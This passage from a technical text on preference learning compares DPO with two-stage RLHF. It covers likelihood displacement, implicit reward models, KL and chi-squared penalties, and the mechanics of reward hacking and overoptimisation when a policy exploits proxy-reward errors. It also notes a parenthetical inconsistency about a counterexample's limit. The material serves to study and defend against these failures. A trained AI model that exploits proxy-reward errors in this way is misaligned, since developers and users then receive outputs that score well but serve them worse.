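DPO uses the Gibbs formula to avoid training a separate reward model. With a tabular policy and unlimited data, it finds the same policy as two-stage training, which fits a reward model and then optimises the policy against it. With a language model, the two methods can differ even in which response they make more likely.

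### The derivation in three links

The first link inverts the Gibbs formula, which expresses the reward through its best policy π*:

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x).

The equation requires π* to be the best of all possible distributions. The best policy that a particular network can represent generally doesn't satisfy it.

The second link puts this reward into the Bradley-Terry model, where β log Z(x) cancels like any other constant for the prompt:

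P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ( β log( π*(y₁ | x)/π_ref(y₁ | x) ) − β log( π*(y₂ | x)/π_ref(y₂ | x) ) ).

This step assumes that people choose as the Bradley-Terry model says and that both responses answer the same prompt.

The third link replaces π* with the trainable policy π_θ and fits it by maximum likelihood. The fitted policy is π* if the network can represent π*, the data determine the preference between any two responses, and training reaches the minimum of the loss. Under these conditions, two-stage training also ends at π*, because its reward model recovers r up to a constant for each prompt.

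The cancellation in the second link still holds for a neural network, but the other two links require conditions that a network trained on a finite sample may not meet.

### A policy that cannot express the reward

The quantity β log(π_θ/π_ref) is the policy's implicit reward. A network with d parameters can express at most a d-dimensional family of implicit rewards, while the true reward has a separate value for every prompt and response. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove that DPO picks the member of this family that minimises

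Σ n(x, y, y′) KL( true choice probabilities ‖ choice probabilities under the implicit reward ),

where n(x, y, y′) is the number of times the data compare y with y′. This is the same kind of projection that Pukdee and colleagues found for reward models. In their case no reward fitted people's choices. Here the choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and the misfit comes from the policy.

An example from the paper has one prompt and three responses, A, B and C, with rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely and the expected reward is 2.

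In the policy's implicit reward, A exceeds C by βθ, B exceeds C by −βθ, and A exceeds B by 2βθ. The true gaps are 1, 2 and −1, so fitting the comparison of A with C requires a positive θ, while fitting either of the others requires a negative one. If the data contain 50 comparisons of A with C and 5 of each other pair, the loss at β = 1 is lowest at θ = 0.40.

| Training (β = 1) | θ | Probability of A | Probability of B | Expected reward |
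|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO, mostly A–C comparisons | 0.40 | 47% | 21% | 1.90 |
| DPO, equal numbers of comparisons | −0.43 | 21% | 48% | 2.17 |
| Two-stage training, exact | −1.00 | 9% | 66% | 2.42 |

When most comparisons are between A and C, DPO makes the second-best response the most likely and the best response the least likely, and the policy's reward is lower than it was before training. More data in the same proportions would not help. The labels contain no errors beyond the randomness that the Bradley-Terry model assumes, and the optimiser finds the exact minimum.

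In two-stage training, a reward model with a separate score for each response learns the correct gaps whatever the proportions. The optimiser then chooses θ to maximise expected reward minus the penalty, rather than to predict the comparisons. If the reward is accurate, this cannot reduce the expected reward. The penalty starts at zero and is never negative, so any policy whose objective is at least as high as the starting policy's must also have at least as high an expected reward. This holds even if the optimiser stops early, provided it hasn't lowered the objective.

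Two-stage training does better here only because its reward model is more flexible than its policy. If the reward model also had one parameter, u, and could only give the scores u, −u and 0, it would learn u = 0.40. The second stage would then return θ = 0.40, as DPO does.

The general analysis by Gopalan and colleagues assumes a large β, which keeps the policy close enough to the reference to treat the implicit reward as linear in the parameters. The example doesn't need this assumption because its reward gaps are exactly proportional to θ. DPO therefore returns θ = 0.40/β, and the expected reward falls at every β. This disproves the claim that the two methods are always equivalent, but a policy with one parameter is an extreme case, so we can't use it to estimate how much a network with billions of parameters loses.

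### Adding the missing freedom

Gopalan and colleagues propose a remedy called AuxDPO. It adds an adjustable offset δ(x, y) to the implicit reward of each training response, so that the sum can match rewards the policy alone cannot express. Unrestricted offsets could explain all the preferences without any change to the policy. AuxDPO therefore allows only offsets that satisfy

E[ δ(x, y) ∇ log π_ref(y | x) ] = 0,

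with the average taken over the reference policy's responses. For large β, adding such an offset to the reward would not change the result of two-stage training.

In the three-response example, this condition means that A and B must have the same offset. Subtracting 1 from every reward gives 1, 2 and 0, which leaves the preferences unchanged. These rewards are the sum of the implicit rewards (−0.5, 0.5 and 0) and the offsets (1.5, 1.5 and 0). At β = 1, AuxDPO therefore returns θ = −0.5, with an expected reward of 2.20, whatever the proportions of the comparisons. θ moves in the right direction, but only about half as far as in exact two-stage training, because β = 1 is too small for the approximation to be accurate.

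The theorem also doesn't cover the version of AuxDPO used for large models. These models usually have far more parameters than there are training responses, so the responses' gradients are generally linearly independent. Only offsets of zero then satisfy the condition exactly on the training responses, and AuxDPO becomes ordinary DPO. The implementation for large models instead penalises violations of the condition within each batch and adds a small bonus for non-zero offsets.

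It nevertheless performed well. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. IPO and DPOP are other variants of DPO.

| Method | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
| IPO | 31.7% | 47.2% |
| DPOP | 32.6% | 48.3% |
| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

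In a separate test of whether three models gave the better response a higher probability, AuxDPO came first in eleven of twelve comparisons and second to IPO in the other. These language model experiments didn't include two-stage training, so they don't show whether AuxDPO closes the gap that motivated it.

### When the preferred response becomes less likely

The DPO loss falls whenever the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, even if both become less likely. Suppose both start at 30%, and training takes the preferred response to 20% and the rejected one to 2%. The preferred response is now ten times as likely as the rejected one, but 38 percentage points of probability have moved to other responses. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of preferred responses.

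In a softmax table, a small gradient step on a single pair cannot cause this, because it raises the preferred response's score, lowers the rejected response's score by the same amount and leaves all other scores unchanged. In a language model, the scores of all tokens depend on a shared internal vector, the hidden embedding, which training moves towards the preferred token's own vector and away from the rejected token's.

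For example, one coordinate might measure how negative an answer is, with values of 1 for "No", 2 for "Never" and −1 for "Yes". A model can learn to prefer "No" to "Never" by becoming less negative. If this changes the three scores by −1, −2 and +1, probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20% become 28%, 3% and 69%. The model has learned the preference, but its most likely answer is now "Yes". Training also adjusts the tokens' own vectors, which pushes "No" back up, so the outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

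Razin and colleagues observed this in real models. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on a single prompt to prefer "No" to "Never". Averaged over ten runs, each with a different prompt, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes". In a more realistic test, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own responses. Its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals, so the model was often trained to prefer one refusal to a very similar one.

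Their theory leads to a practical test. For each pair, it adds up the hidden embeddings along the preferred response to get H⁺, does the same for the rejected response to get H⁻, and computes

⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖².

A high score means that the two responses are similar in the way that causes displacement. On UltraFeedback, the probability of preferred responses consistently fell more in groups of pairs with higher scores, while the edit distance between the two responses did not predict the falls. Computing the score takes one pass through the data and no training. Keeping only the 5% of safety pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop in refusals and raised the refusal rate more than adding a loss term that imitates the preferred responses.

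Displacement is sometimes correct. In an earlier example, three equally likely answers had rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the Gibbs policy at β = 0.25 gave the middle one a probability of 12%. If the data compare only the middle and worst answers, the middle answer is preferred, but its probability should still fall from 33% to 12%. Whether displacement is an error depends on whether the lost probability goes to the best answer or to something worse.

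Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) simulated this case in *The Importance of Online Data*. In their first simulation, 100 responses shared 16 features, and the comparisons covered only 50 responses, excluding the best one. DPO made the preferred responses less likely and correctly made the unseen best response more likely. In a second simulation, the responses shared no features, and DPO raised the average probability of unseen responses without any information about their quality. Shared parameters can therefore shift probability toward good or bad responses, and the value of the loss doesn't show which.

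### What the data must cover

DPO also needs the data to cover the responses the trained policy might produce. Suppose β = 0.1 and the implicit reward is accurate to within 0.01 on every response in the data. If it is 0.01 too low on all of them, the policy gives each one only exp(−0.01/0.1), or about 0.90, times its correct probability. The missing probability of almost 10% must go to responses outside the data, and the loss does not depend on which ones. If it all goes to one string with a reference probability of 10^−30, that string adds about 6.3 to the KL divergence, which lowers the objective by 0.63.

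Song and colleagues turn this into a theorem. They assume that the data come from the reference policy and define global coverage as

π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ≤ C

for every policy π in the class, every prompt and every response. If the implicit reward has a mean squared error of ε on the reference policy's responses, DPO's shortfall from the optimum is at most of the order of C√ε. If global coverage fails, some policy with the same small error has an objective of minus infinity. The proof shows that such a policy exists, but not that DPO would choose it.

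Gopalan and colleagues argue that global coverage is not sufficient, because DPO fails in their example even though C = 3. Their result is compatible with the bound, which also requires ε to be small. A policy that cannot express the reward does not meet that condition.

For two-stage training, Song and colleagues prove a similar bound under a weaker condition. The second stage samples responses from the current policy and directly penalises its KL divergence from the reference policy, with weight β. If the learned reward stays between −R and R, this divergence cannot exceed 2R/β, so the condition requires coverage only of policies within that limit.

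The weaker condition helps less than it seems to at the values of β in use. With a softmax, C is always finite, but it can be enormous. With R = 1 and β = 0.04, the permitted KL divergence is 50. A policy within that limit can still give a probability of about 2% to a string with a reference probability of 10^−1000. The largest ratio of policy to reference probability for that string is about 10^1000 without the KL limit and 2 × 10^998 with it, so both bounds are vacuous. A developer can't use the theorem to decide how much data to collect, but its proof shows that DPO lacks a penalty measured on the policy's own responses.

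The same paper adds this penalty in a method called HyPO, which trains on the DPO loss and also estimates the KL divergence from samples of the current policy's responses, which need no labels. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO had a win rate of 50.5%, as judged by GPT-4, while DPO's was 44.4%. HyPO's KL divergence from the reference policy was 49, and DPO's was 69. HyPO still had a lower win rate than PPO, so the missing penalty probably isn't DPO's only disadvantage.

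### A language model as its own reward model

The third link also assumes that fitting an implicit reward is as good as fitting an explicit one. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tests this by training both kinds of reward model from the same language models, with the same data and loss. The explicit model computes its score from the hidden embedding of the complete response, while the implicit model uses β log(π_θ/π_ref).

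The main experiments used three random seeds and six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows how often each kind of reward model gave the better response a higher score.

| Training data and test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| General chat: similar responses | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat: paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat: mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
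| Mathematics: similar problems | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics: a different mathematics benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics: chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Explicit models were much more accurate when the wording changed. In a simpler experiment, both kinds learned to score four phrases that express agreement above four that express disagreement. On paraphrases of these, the explicit models were always right, while the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time.

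A simplified case shows why. Suppose every response is one token, the hidden embeddings are fixed, and training adjusts only the vector used to compute each token's score. Training on a comparison of "yes" with "no" then changes only those two tokens' vectors. Two tokens that never appear in training, such as "agreed" and "never", keep their old scores, so their implicit rewards remain equal and don't rank one above the other. An explicit reward model can rank them better than chance, because it scores the embedding of the finished response, and responses with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings.

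Another possible explanation is that an implicit reward model must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. The same study tested this with a puzzle whose solution is a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. The implicit models recognised valid routes in 99.3% of test comparisons, slightly more than the explicit models' 98.0%, but generated no valid routes.

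These results are strong evidence that the two kinds of reward generalise differently. Explicit reward models are not always better, though, since the implicit ones did better when moved from chat to mathematics and code. The study measured only how well the models ranked given responses. A policy may produce quite different ones, on which either reward could be wrong.

### When DPO is a good substitute

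DPO has solid theoretical support if the policy can express the optimum. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) studies policies whose probabilities are proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of fixed features. If the optimal and reference policies both have this form, the difference between their log-probabilities is a weighted sum of the same features, up to a constant for each prompt, and DPO becomes logistic regression. Two-stage training with a linear reward reduces to the same problem, so the usual error rate, proportional to 1/√n for n comparisons, also applies to DPO. A language model learns its features during training, so the result is at best an approximation for small changes to the model.

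*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares the methods when this condition fails, assuming unlimited data and exact optimisation.

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can express the optimum | Both methods reach the optimum | DPO is at least as good |
| Policy cannot | Two-stage training is at least as good | Either can be better |

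InstructGPT's largest policy had 175 billion parameters and its reward model only 6 billion, so a limited reward model is a realistic possibility. DPO can then have the advantage, because it skips reward learning, which may lose information. If both models are limited in exactly the same way, the two methods give the same result, as in the three-response example with a one-parameter reward model.

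Online DPO repeatedly samples new pairs from the current policy and gets them labelled, so the comparisons reflect the responses that the policy produces. In the three-response example with β = 1, repeating this until the policy stops changing gives θ = −0.87 and an expected reward of 2.36, close to the 2.42 of exact two-stage training. Shi and colleagues prove that if the pairs are chosen suitably and the implicit reward is already close to the true one, the gradient of online DPO approximates that of the KL-regularised objective. They also construct a case in which the policy cannot represent the optimum and online DPO remains worse than two-stage training.

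With finite data, two-stage training can have an advantage over DPO even when the reward model and the policy are both expressive enough. Suppose that only k of d features affect the reward and that there are n training samples. Shi and colleagues show that a reward model fitted on the assumption that few features matter can have an error of the order of k log(d)/n, while DPO's error is at least of the order of d/n. With 10,000 features of which 10 matter, the two rates differ by a factor of about 100, ignoring constants. But Razin and colleagues point out that this construction uses unusual models and an estimator tailored to the particular reward. Ordinary reward model training does not search for a small set of relevant features in this way.

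The experiments favour online methods overall. Song and colleagues cite several studies from 2024 in which methods that sample from the current policy outperformed those that use only a fixed dataset. But DPO has worked well for general instruction following, and Razin and colleagues take this to suggest that likelihood displacement is often harmless there. DPO is a reasonable choice when the two responses in each pair differ clearly and resemble what the trained model will write. It is riskier when most pairs contain two similar responses, as in the refusal experiment, or when the policy moves far from the responses that people compared.

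## Does staying close to the reference model protect against reward errors?

Developers add the KL penalty mainly because rewards contain mistakes. They hope that if the reward is accurate on average for the reference policy's responses, and the penalty keeps the trained policy close to the reference policy, the trained policy will also do well under the true reward. This is correct for small departures from the reference policy. For the larger departures common in fine-tuning, the available bounds are vacuous, and the penalty fails in some simple cases.

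### Could a reward be safe without a penalty?

No penalty would be needed if errors in the reward could never mislead training. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy (the reward that training optimises) hackable if one policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward, and unhackable if this never happens. In the paper's example, a robot cleans a house in which all three rooms matter equally. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, but lower on the true reward.

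The condition is much stricter when policies can choose answers at random. The two rewards in the earlier example rank three answers in the same order, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 and proxy rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0. A policy that always gives the middle answer earns 0.9 under the proxy and 0.5 under the true reward. A policy that gives the best answer 80% of the time and the worst 20% earns 0.8 under both, so the proxy ranks the two policies in the wrong order.

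Skalse and colleagues prove that pairs of rewards are typically hackable when states and actions are finite. Suppose the set of policies contains an open region, meaning that it includes some policy and every policy reached by a small enough change to its action probabilities. Then two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The same result holds for the set of near-optimal policies, because it also contains an open region.

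A network with shared parameters can reach only a small subset of all possible policies. This subset generally contains no open region, so the theorem doesn't formally apply. The paper gives one infinite set of this kind that allows an unhackable proxy and one that doesn't. It also proves that every finite set of policies allows some unhackable proxy with a different ranking. Weights stored with finite precision define a finite set, but the result doesn't establish whether a particular reward model is safe. The example with three answers applies to any language model that can produce those two policies.

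The definition is also very strict, as the paper acknowledges, because it counts pairs of policies that training would never encounter. The practical conclusion is that developers must limit either the set of policies or the amount of optimisation.

### The change of measure

Let e(y) be the error in the reward of response y, and let ε be its root mean square under the reference policy. To find the average error under a new policy π, we reweight the reference policy's responses by the ratio of the two probabilities. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

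E_π|e| = E_ref[ (π/π_ref) |e| ] ≤ ε √( 1 + χ²(π ‖ π_ref) ),

where the chi-squared divergence χ²(π ‖ π_ref) is the average of π/π_ref over the new policy's responses, minus 1. The inequality holds for networks as well as tables. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, prove a version for the difference between two responses' rewards, since preference data determine only differences.

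The bound can be exact. Suppose a reward model gives 1 instead of 0 to 1% of the reference policy's responses and makes no other mistakes, so ε = 0.1. A policy that writes only those responses has a χ² divergence of 99, so the bound allows an average error of 0.1 × √100 = 1, which equals the actual error. The KL divergence of this policy is only log 100, about 4.6.

A small KL divergence from the reference policy does not guarantee a small χ² divergence. For example, suppose a policy copies the reference policy 99% of the time and otherwise writes one particular string. If the string's reference probability is 10^−6, the KL divergence is 0.08 and the factor √(1 + χ²) is 10. If the reference probability is 10^−12, the KL divergence rises only to 0.22, but the factor rises to 10,000.

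A low KL divergence does give some protection when errors are bounded. If no error is larger than 1 and their average size under the reference policy is m, their average size under π is at most

( KL(π ‖ π_ref) + log 2 ) / log(1/m).

With m = 0.01 and a KL divergence of 1, the bound is 0.37. At a divergence of 4, it exceeds 1 and is vacuous. Since m appears only inside a logarithm, a much better reward model lets the policy move only slightly further from the reference model.

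The χ² bound is no more useful for typical models, because 1 + χ² is at least exp(KL). In the previous section's summarisation experiment, the method with the extra KL penalty ended with a KL divergence of 49. The factor √(1 + χ²) is then at least 4 × 10^10, so for a reward between 0 and 1, the bound is informative only if ε is below about 2 × 10^−11.

### Watching a proxy fail

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of a proxy that looks good until training optimises it. The reference policy produces three responses with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the proxy scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Under the reference policy, proxy and quality have a correlation of 0.88 because the response that the proxy overrates is rare. The table shows the exact Gibbs policy for several values of β.

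| β | Proxy reward | True quality | KL | χ² | Guaranteed quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0 | 0 | 0.74 |
| 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 2.9 | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 2.30 | 23 | 0.54 |
| 0.001 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 3.91 | 49 | 0.37 |

True quality rises and then falls below its starting point, although the optimiser makes no mistakes and the proxy reward keeps rising.

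The last column comes from a theorem by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*. If ρ is the correlation between proxy and true reward under the reference policy, and both gains are in standard deviations under that policy, then

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) × [ proxy gain − √( (1 − ρ²) χ² ) ].

The theorem therefore supports subtracting a multiple of √χ² from the proxy reward. If the right-hand side is positive, the true reward has risen. A developer could estimate ρ from a labelled sample of the reference policy's responses. Estimating χ² is harder because a few rare responses with very large probability ratios can dominate it.

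Laidlaw and colleagues also fine-tuned language models, using a large reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. The true reward was 16.37 before training. After training, its median over five seeds was 16.94 with a χ² penalty and 16.81 with a KL penalty, each at its best coefficient, but only 9.16 with no penalty.

For agents, the form of the penalty matters more. A small change in each action can lead to very different states later, so Laidlaw and colleagues penalise a policy for visiting states and actions more or less often than the reference policy does. In a simulation of insulin dosing, this raised the true reward from −72,600 to −47,600. A χ² penalty on the action probabilities alone did not improve the reward, which was −74,800.

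### A one-line change to DPO

A counterexample by Huang and colleagues shows how the penalty can fail with limited data. It has one prompt and n comparisons. The reference policy gives a safe response with probability 1/2, each of two rare responses with probability 1/(2n), and a fourth response the rest of the time. The safe response has a reward of 0.5 and the fourth has 0. One of the rare responses has a reward of 1 and the other has 0, but the developer doesn't know which is which.

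With n = 1,000, there is about a 14% chance that neither rare response appears in the data. The correct reward function and one that swaps the rare responses' rewards then fit the comparisons equally well. The swapped function has a mean squared error of only 0.001 under the reference policy, but if training picks it, the Gibbs policy at β = 0.04 gives the worthless rare response 99.6% of the time. Low training error therefore doesn't imply low regret, the shortfall from the policy we want to match (here, always giving the safe response). A larger β helps in this example, but a more elaborate construction in the paper makes DPO fail at every β.

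The remedy, called χPO, replaces each log-ratio in the DPO loss,

log( π_θ/π_ref ), with π_θ/π_ref + log( π_θ/π_ref ),

and clips the difference between the two responses' terms. The added ratio corresponds to a χ² penalty on top of the KL penalty. At the optimum, a response's probability can then rise by a factor of at most about 1 + R/β, where R is the range of the reward. Under KL alone, the limit is about exp(R/β). In the example, with the same wrong reward and the same β, the new optimum writes the safe response 99.4% of the time and the worthless one 0.6%.

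Penalizing χ² divergence from the reference model is a form of pessimism: it judges a policy by a cautious estimate of its reward. The proxy reward's possible error grows with √(1 + χ²), while the penalty grows with χ². After subtracting a penalty of βχ², the proxy therefore overestimates any policy's true reward by at most ε²/(4β) + β, where ε is the proxy's root-mean-square error under the reference model. No comparable limit exists for the KL penalty.

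The resulting theorem compares the trained policy with any other policy π*. With a suitable β, the shortfall is at most a constant times

V e^(2R) √( C(π*) log(|Π|/δ) / n ), where C(π*) = 1 + χ²(π* ‖ π_ref).

Here V is an upper bound on differences in implicit reward, |Π| is the number of policies in the class, and δ is the permitted chance of failure. The data need to cover only the comparison policy well, whereas the corresponding bound for DPO depends on the worst-covered policy in the class. The theorem assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the responses come from the reference policy, and that the network can represent the new optimum. The first assumption is essential, because Huang and colleagues prove that for general preferences no algorithm can have a guarantee that depends only on how well the data cover a solution.

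A developer can't use the bound to decide how many comparisons to collect. Picking the best of 16 samples has C of about 8, so the theorem guarantees that the learned policy will match that policy given enough data. But for a network with a billion 16-bit weights, log |Π| is about 10^10. With R = 1, V = 2 and a constant of 1, the bound requires about 2 × 10^15 comparisons to guarantee a shortfall below 0.1.

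In practice, χPO's main advantage is that it tolerates poor settings. Huang and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts and measured its win rate against a fixed baseline, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
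| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

With each method at its best setting, the difference is within the noise. The results in the other rows partly reflect the stronger penalty that χPO applies at the same β.

*SquareχPO* (2025) adapts χPO to labels that are corrupted or randomised for privacy. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) proposes PEPO, which had higher win rates than χPO on every model tested. χPO's guarantee does not hold when the responses come from an unknown source, as in many public datasets. PEPO's advantage narrowed when the reference policy had written the responses.

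### Heavy-tailed errors

A different failure arises when the reward has no upper limit. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−at) with a > 0. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the reference policy's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed, there are policies with arbitrarily high average proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

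Their construction raises the total probability of responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold t to c/t, and leaves relative probabilities unchanged both among those responses and among the rest. The responses above t therefore add at least c to the average proxy reward. Suppose c = 10 and the reference policy exceeds t with probability t^(−3). At t = 1,000, the new policy writes such responses 1% of the time and has a KL divergence of 0.15. At t = 1,000,000, it writes them 0.001% of the time and the divergence falls to 0.0003, but they still add at least 10 to the average. If the high scores are due to errors, true quality hardly changes, since almost all responses are the same as before. With an exponential tail, e^(−t), the divergence would be about 10 in both cases.

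For a heavy-tailed reward, the sum that normalises the Gibbs policy is infinite, so the KL-regularised objective has no optimum at any β. The result extends from distributions of rewards to text because a token-by-token policy can produce any distribution over responses. But the theorem shows only that harmful policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues note that whether training finds one depends on the training dynamics.

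Reward errors don't reduce quality if they are light-tailed and independent of it. Write the proxy as v + x, where v is true quality and x is the error. The Gibbs policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(v/β) exp(x/β). If v and x are independent under the reference policy, selecting for x doesn't change the distribution of v, so quality improves exactly as it would with the true reward. The only drawback is a larger KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that if quality has no upper limit, average quality then grows without limit as β falls to zero.

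The error must be independent of quality; it isn't enough for it to average zero at every level of quality. In a counterexample from the same paper, quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the proxy reward has a large, normally distributed error when quality is between −1 and 1 and no error otherwise. If we keep only responses above a high proxy reward threshold, almost all of them score highly because of the error. As the threshold rises, their average quality approaches 1 (the paper gives the limit as 0), while their proxy reward grows without bound.

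To see which case applies, Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They used each model to score 30,000 random token sequences, and the larger one to score 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The scores looked light-tailed, except that the larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. Writing the best one 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

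This is reasonable evidence that those two models were not vulnerable to the construction, but weaker evidence about other rewards. Sampling can't reach the far tail, the search covered a tiny fraction of possible strings, and the tests measured the reward instead of its error. Rewards such as trading profits can be naturally heavy-tailed, and capping them would remove the incentive to avoid rare large losses. Rewards between 0 and 1 cannot have heavy tails, but the earlier example of a reward model that is wrong about 1% of responses shows that bounded errors can also ruin a policy.

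### How far can training go before quality falls?

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first systematic measurements. A reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the human labellers, and smaller models learned from its choices. They then optimised a policy against the smaller models and measured its score under the large one. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the true gain followed

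d(a − b d) for best-of-n sampling and d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b depend on the reward model. Both curves rise and then fall. Larger reward models and more data gave better results, while with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons reward models were barely better than chance.

In these experiments, adding a KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but did not improve the true score. The penalty stopped the policy from moving further from the reference model, as ending training earlier would have done. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

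The decline also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula fits DPO and similar methods. In a small-model experiment in *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025), DPO's win rate fell from 44.7% to 11.8% during training at β = 0.01. But a decline is not inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a constant error in the reward changes nothing, and describes work in which quality can also rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

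Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how large a KL divergence a given amount of preference data can support. They model true rewards as independent normal variables with standard deviation s. If K is the permitted divergence, M the number of comparisons and p the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt, they prove that

true gain ≤ s √( 2 min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) ).

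Once the divergence from the reference model exceeds about log(pM), the data contain no further information to exploit. Because p is unknown, we can tell how the divergence budget should grow with the number of comparisons, M, but not how large it should be. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 would raise the budget by only 6.2 nats. The bound levels off at a divergence of about log(pM), so it explains why gains stop but not why quality falls, which requires reward errors that favour bad responses.

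Aouad and colleagues' experiments covered the same range of data and used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth. The highest true gain grew roughly as √(log M), with R² values between 0.95 and 0.99. But in the main experiment, log M fitted almost as well as its square root (R² of 0.990 against 0.992), so the data support slow growth more firmly than the exact formula. They also selected or reweighted samples from a fixed model instead of training a policy, which kept the KL divergence at about 9 or less.

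Quality can fall very early in training. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports that between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step GRPO run, a legal reasoning model's proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. The logged KL divergence at step 45 was only 0.007. If that figure referred to whole responses, no event's probability could differ from its reference value by more than 6 percentage points, yet accuracy fell by 17. Sampling noise could explain part of the fall, but the logged figure is more likely an average per token. A developer who compares KL budgets between projects needs to check whether each one reports KL per token or per response.

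### Stopping, pessimism and fresh labels

Early stopping works only if developers choose the stopping point with an independent measure of quality, such as human judgements of samples from each checkpoint or an automatic check that was not used in training. The proxy reward is unsuitable because it keeps rising while quality falls, and the training loss can also be misleading. In the PEPO experiments, stopping DPO at its best evaluation loss selected a worse model than other checkpoints.

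Pessimism is useful when the developer can estimate where the reward is uncertain. For rewards that are a weighted sum of fixed features, Zhou and colleagues analyse a method that keeps every set of weights θ consistent with the data and solves

maximise over π: min over θ of ( E_π[r_θ] − E_ref[r_θ] ).

In the four-response example, the two possible rewards disagree about the rare responses, so each rare response has a worst-case reward of 0. The method chooses the safe response, which scores 0.5 under both rewards. The guarantee again depends on how well the data cover the comparison policy, not every policy.

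For neural networks, listing every reward function consistent with the data is impractical. A common substitute is to train several reward models and take the lowest score, but this detects only disagreements among those models. Subtracting E_ref[r_θ] from each model's score is still necessary, because otherwise each model's arbitrary constant for the prompt would affect the minimum.

Fresh labels address the cause of the problem more directly. If people judge responses from the current policy and the developer retrains the reward model on those judgments, the change of measure starts from the current policy instead of the original one. Suppose training raises the probability of a kind of response from 1% to 100%. Without new labels, the error can grow by a factor of √100 = 10. If the developer collects new labels when the probability reaches 10%, the error can grow by a factor of only √10,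 about 3.2, over the rest of training. This assumes that the retrained model is as accurate on the new responses as the old one was on the original ones.

The evidence suggests that each round of training has to be short. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), new labels brought the proxy back into line with expert judgements, but when the proxy learned only from numerical scores, training over-optimised it within 200 steps in every round. A proxy that also learned from the experts' written feedback was considerably more robust. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, likewise reports that repeated retraining slows over-optimisation, with smaller gains each time.

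## Does policy gradient training still converge to the best policy?

The policy gradient formula holds for any network, but even with an error-free reward, following the gradient leads to the best policy only under much stronger conditions. When correct answers are rare, even a method guaranteed to converge can take far too long.

### A gradient that needs no table

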